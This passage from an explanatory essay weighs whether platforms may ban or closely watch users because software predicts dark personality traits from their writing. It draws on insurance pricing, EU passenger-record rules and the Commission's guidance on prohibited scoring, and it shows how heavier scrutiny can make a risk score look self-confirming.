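The simplest objection to punishing Greg is that he hasn't broken any rules. If penalties depend on conduct, people can avoid them by following the rules. Greg would lose his account anyway, and could protect himself only by writing like somebody else.

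Penalties for conduct also don't depend on a prediction being right. A forecast that Dana is a habitual fraudster would be wrong, but banning her is still fair because three people lost their money. Nothing justifies banning Greg if the forecast about him is wrong.

Companies are not courts, and they routinely act on predictions about people. Car insurers, for example, charge young drivers more without waiting for each of them to crash. This example supports mild, open measures much better than it supports a secret score that can end in a ban, because an insurer publishes the rule, a driver can prove their age, and the result is a higher price rather than exclusion.

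Another objection is that the scores aren't good enough, because writing reveals little about dark traits and detectors are biased against some groups. This is a strong reason not to use today's scores, but better software could weaken it. The point about conduct would hold even if the test were perfect, because many people with high psychopathy scores never seriously harm anyone.

People also can't contest a trait the way they can contest an accusation. Ben could show that somebody else had used his account, and Dana could produce any postal receipts she had. Greg can't produce a document that proves he is not a psychopath. He could take a questionnaire, but a sceptical moderator would point out that a manipulative person would lie on it. If he found out that swearing had raised his score, he could lower it by no longer swearing, without changing his character.

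### Is it fair to watch someone more closely?

Sanchez Viera and Khoury favoured a compromise in which predictions can direct human attention but never justify a penalty. A moderator would look at Greg's account first, find only complaints about a printer, and take no action.

In the EU, software checks air passenger records for possible links to terrorism and serious crime. The Court of Justice requires a person to review every match individually, using objective criteria, before the authorities take any action against the passenger.

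However, attention can be a burden too. Among the uses of AI that the European Commission thinks are probably banned is a police system that scores children partly on their links to siblings or friends with high scores. The immediate results are extra inspections, monitoring and referrals to youth services. Another example is a tax authority that uses traits such as dual nationality to decide whose returns to investigate. In both cases the prediction only leads to a closer look, and the Commission still treats it as serious enough to prohibit. (A forum has much less power over people than the police or a tax office, so the comparison is imperfect.)

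Watching someone closely can also make a prediction about them look correct. Suppose two users each break a minor rule four times a year, on a site that bans people after three confirmed violations. Moderators read everything the first user posts because he has a high risk score, but only a tenth of what the second user posts. The first will be banned after about nine months and the second after about seven and a half years. Anyone who checks the records will conclude that the score identified the worse user, although both broke the rule equally often.

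A platform can reduce this problem by mixing flagged accounts with randomly chosen ones and not telling reviewers which are which. Reviewers would then look equally hard at both groups, and the platform could compare how often they find violations in each. It can also let a flag expire if the reviewer finds nothing, so that Greg isn't under suspicion for years because of his vocabulary.

None of this removes the intrusion, which is worse if reviewers read private messages. Greg would probably never know about it. The GDPR entitles him to ask what data a company holds about him, including scores, but he would first have to suspect that somebody had scored him.
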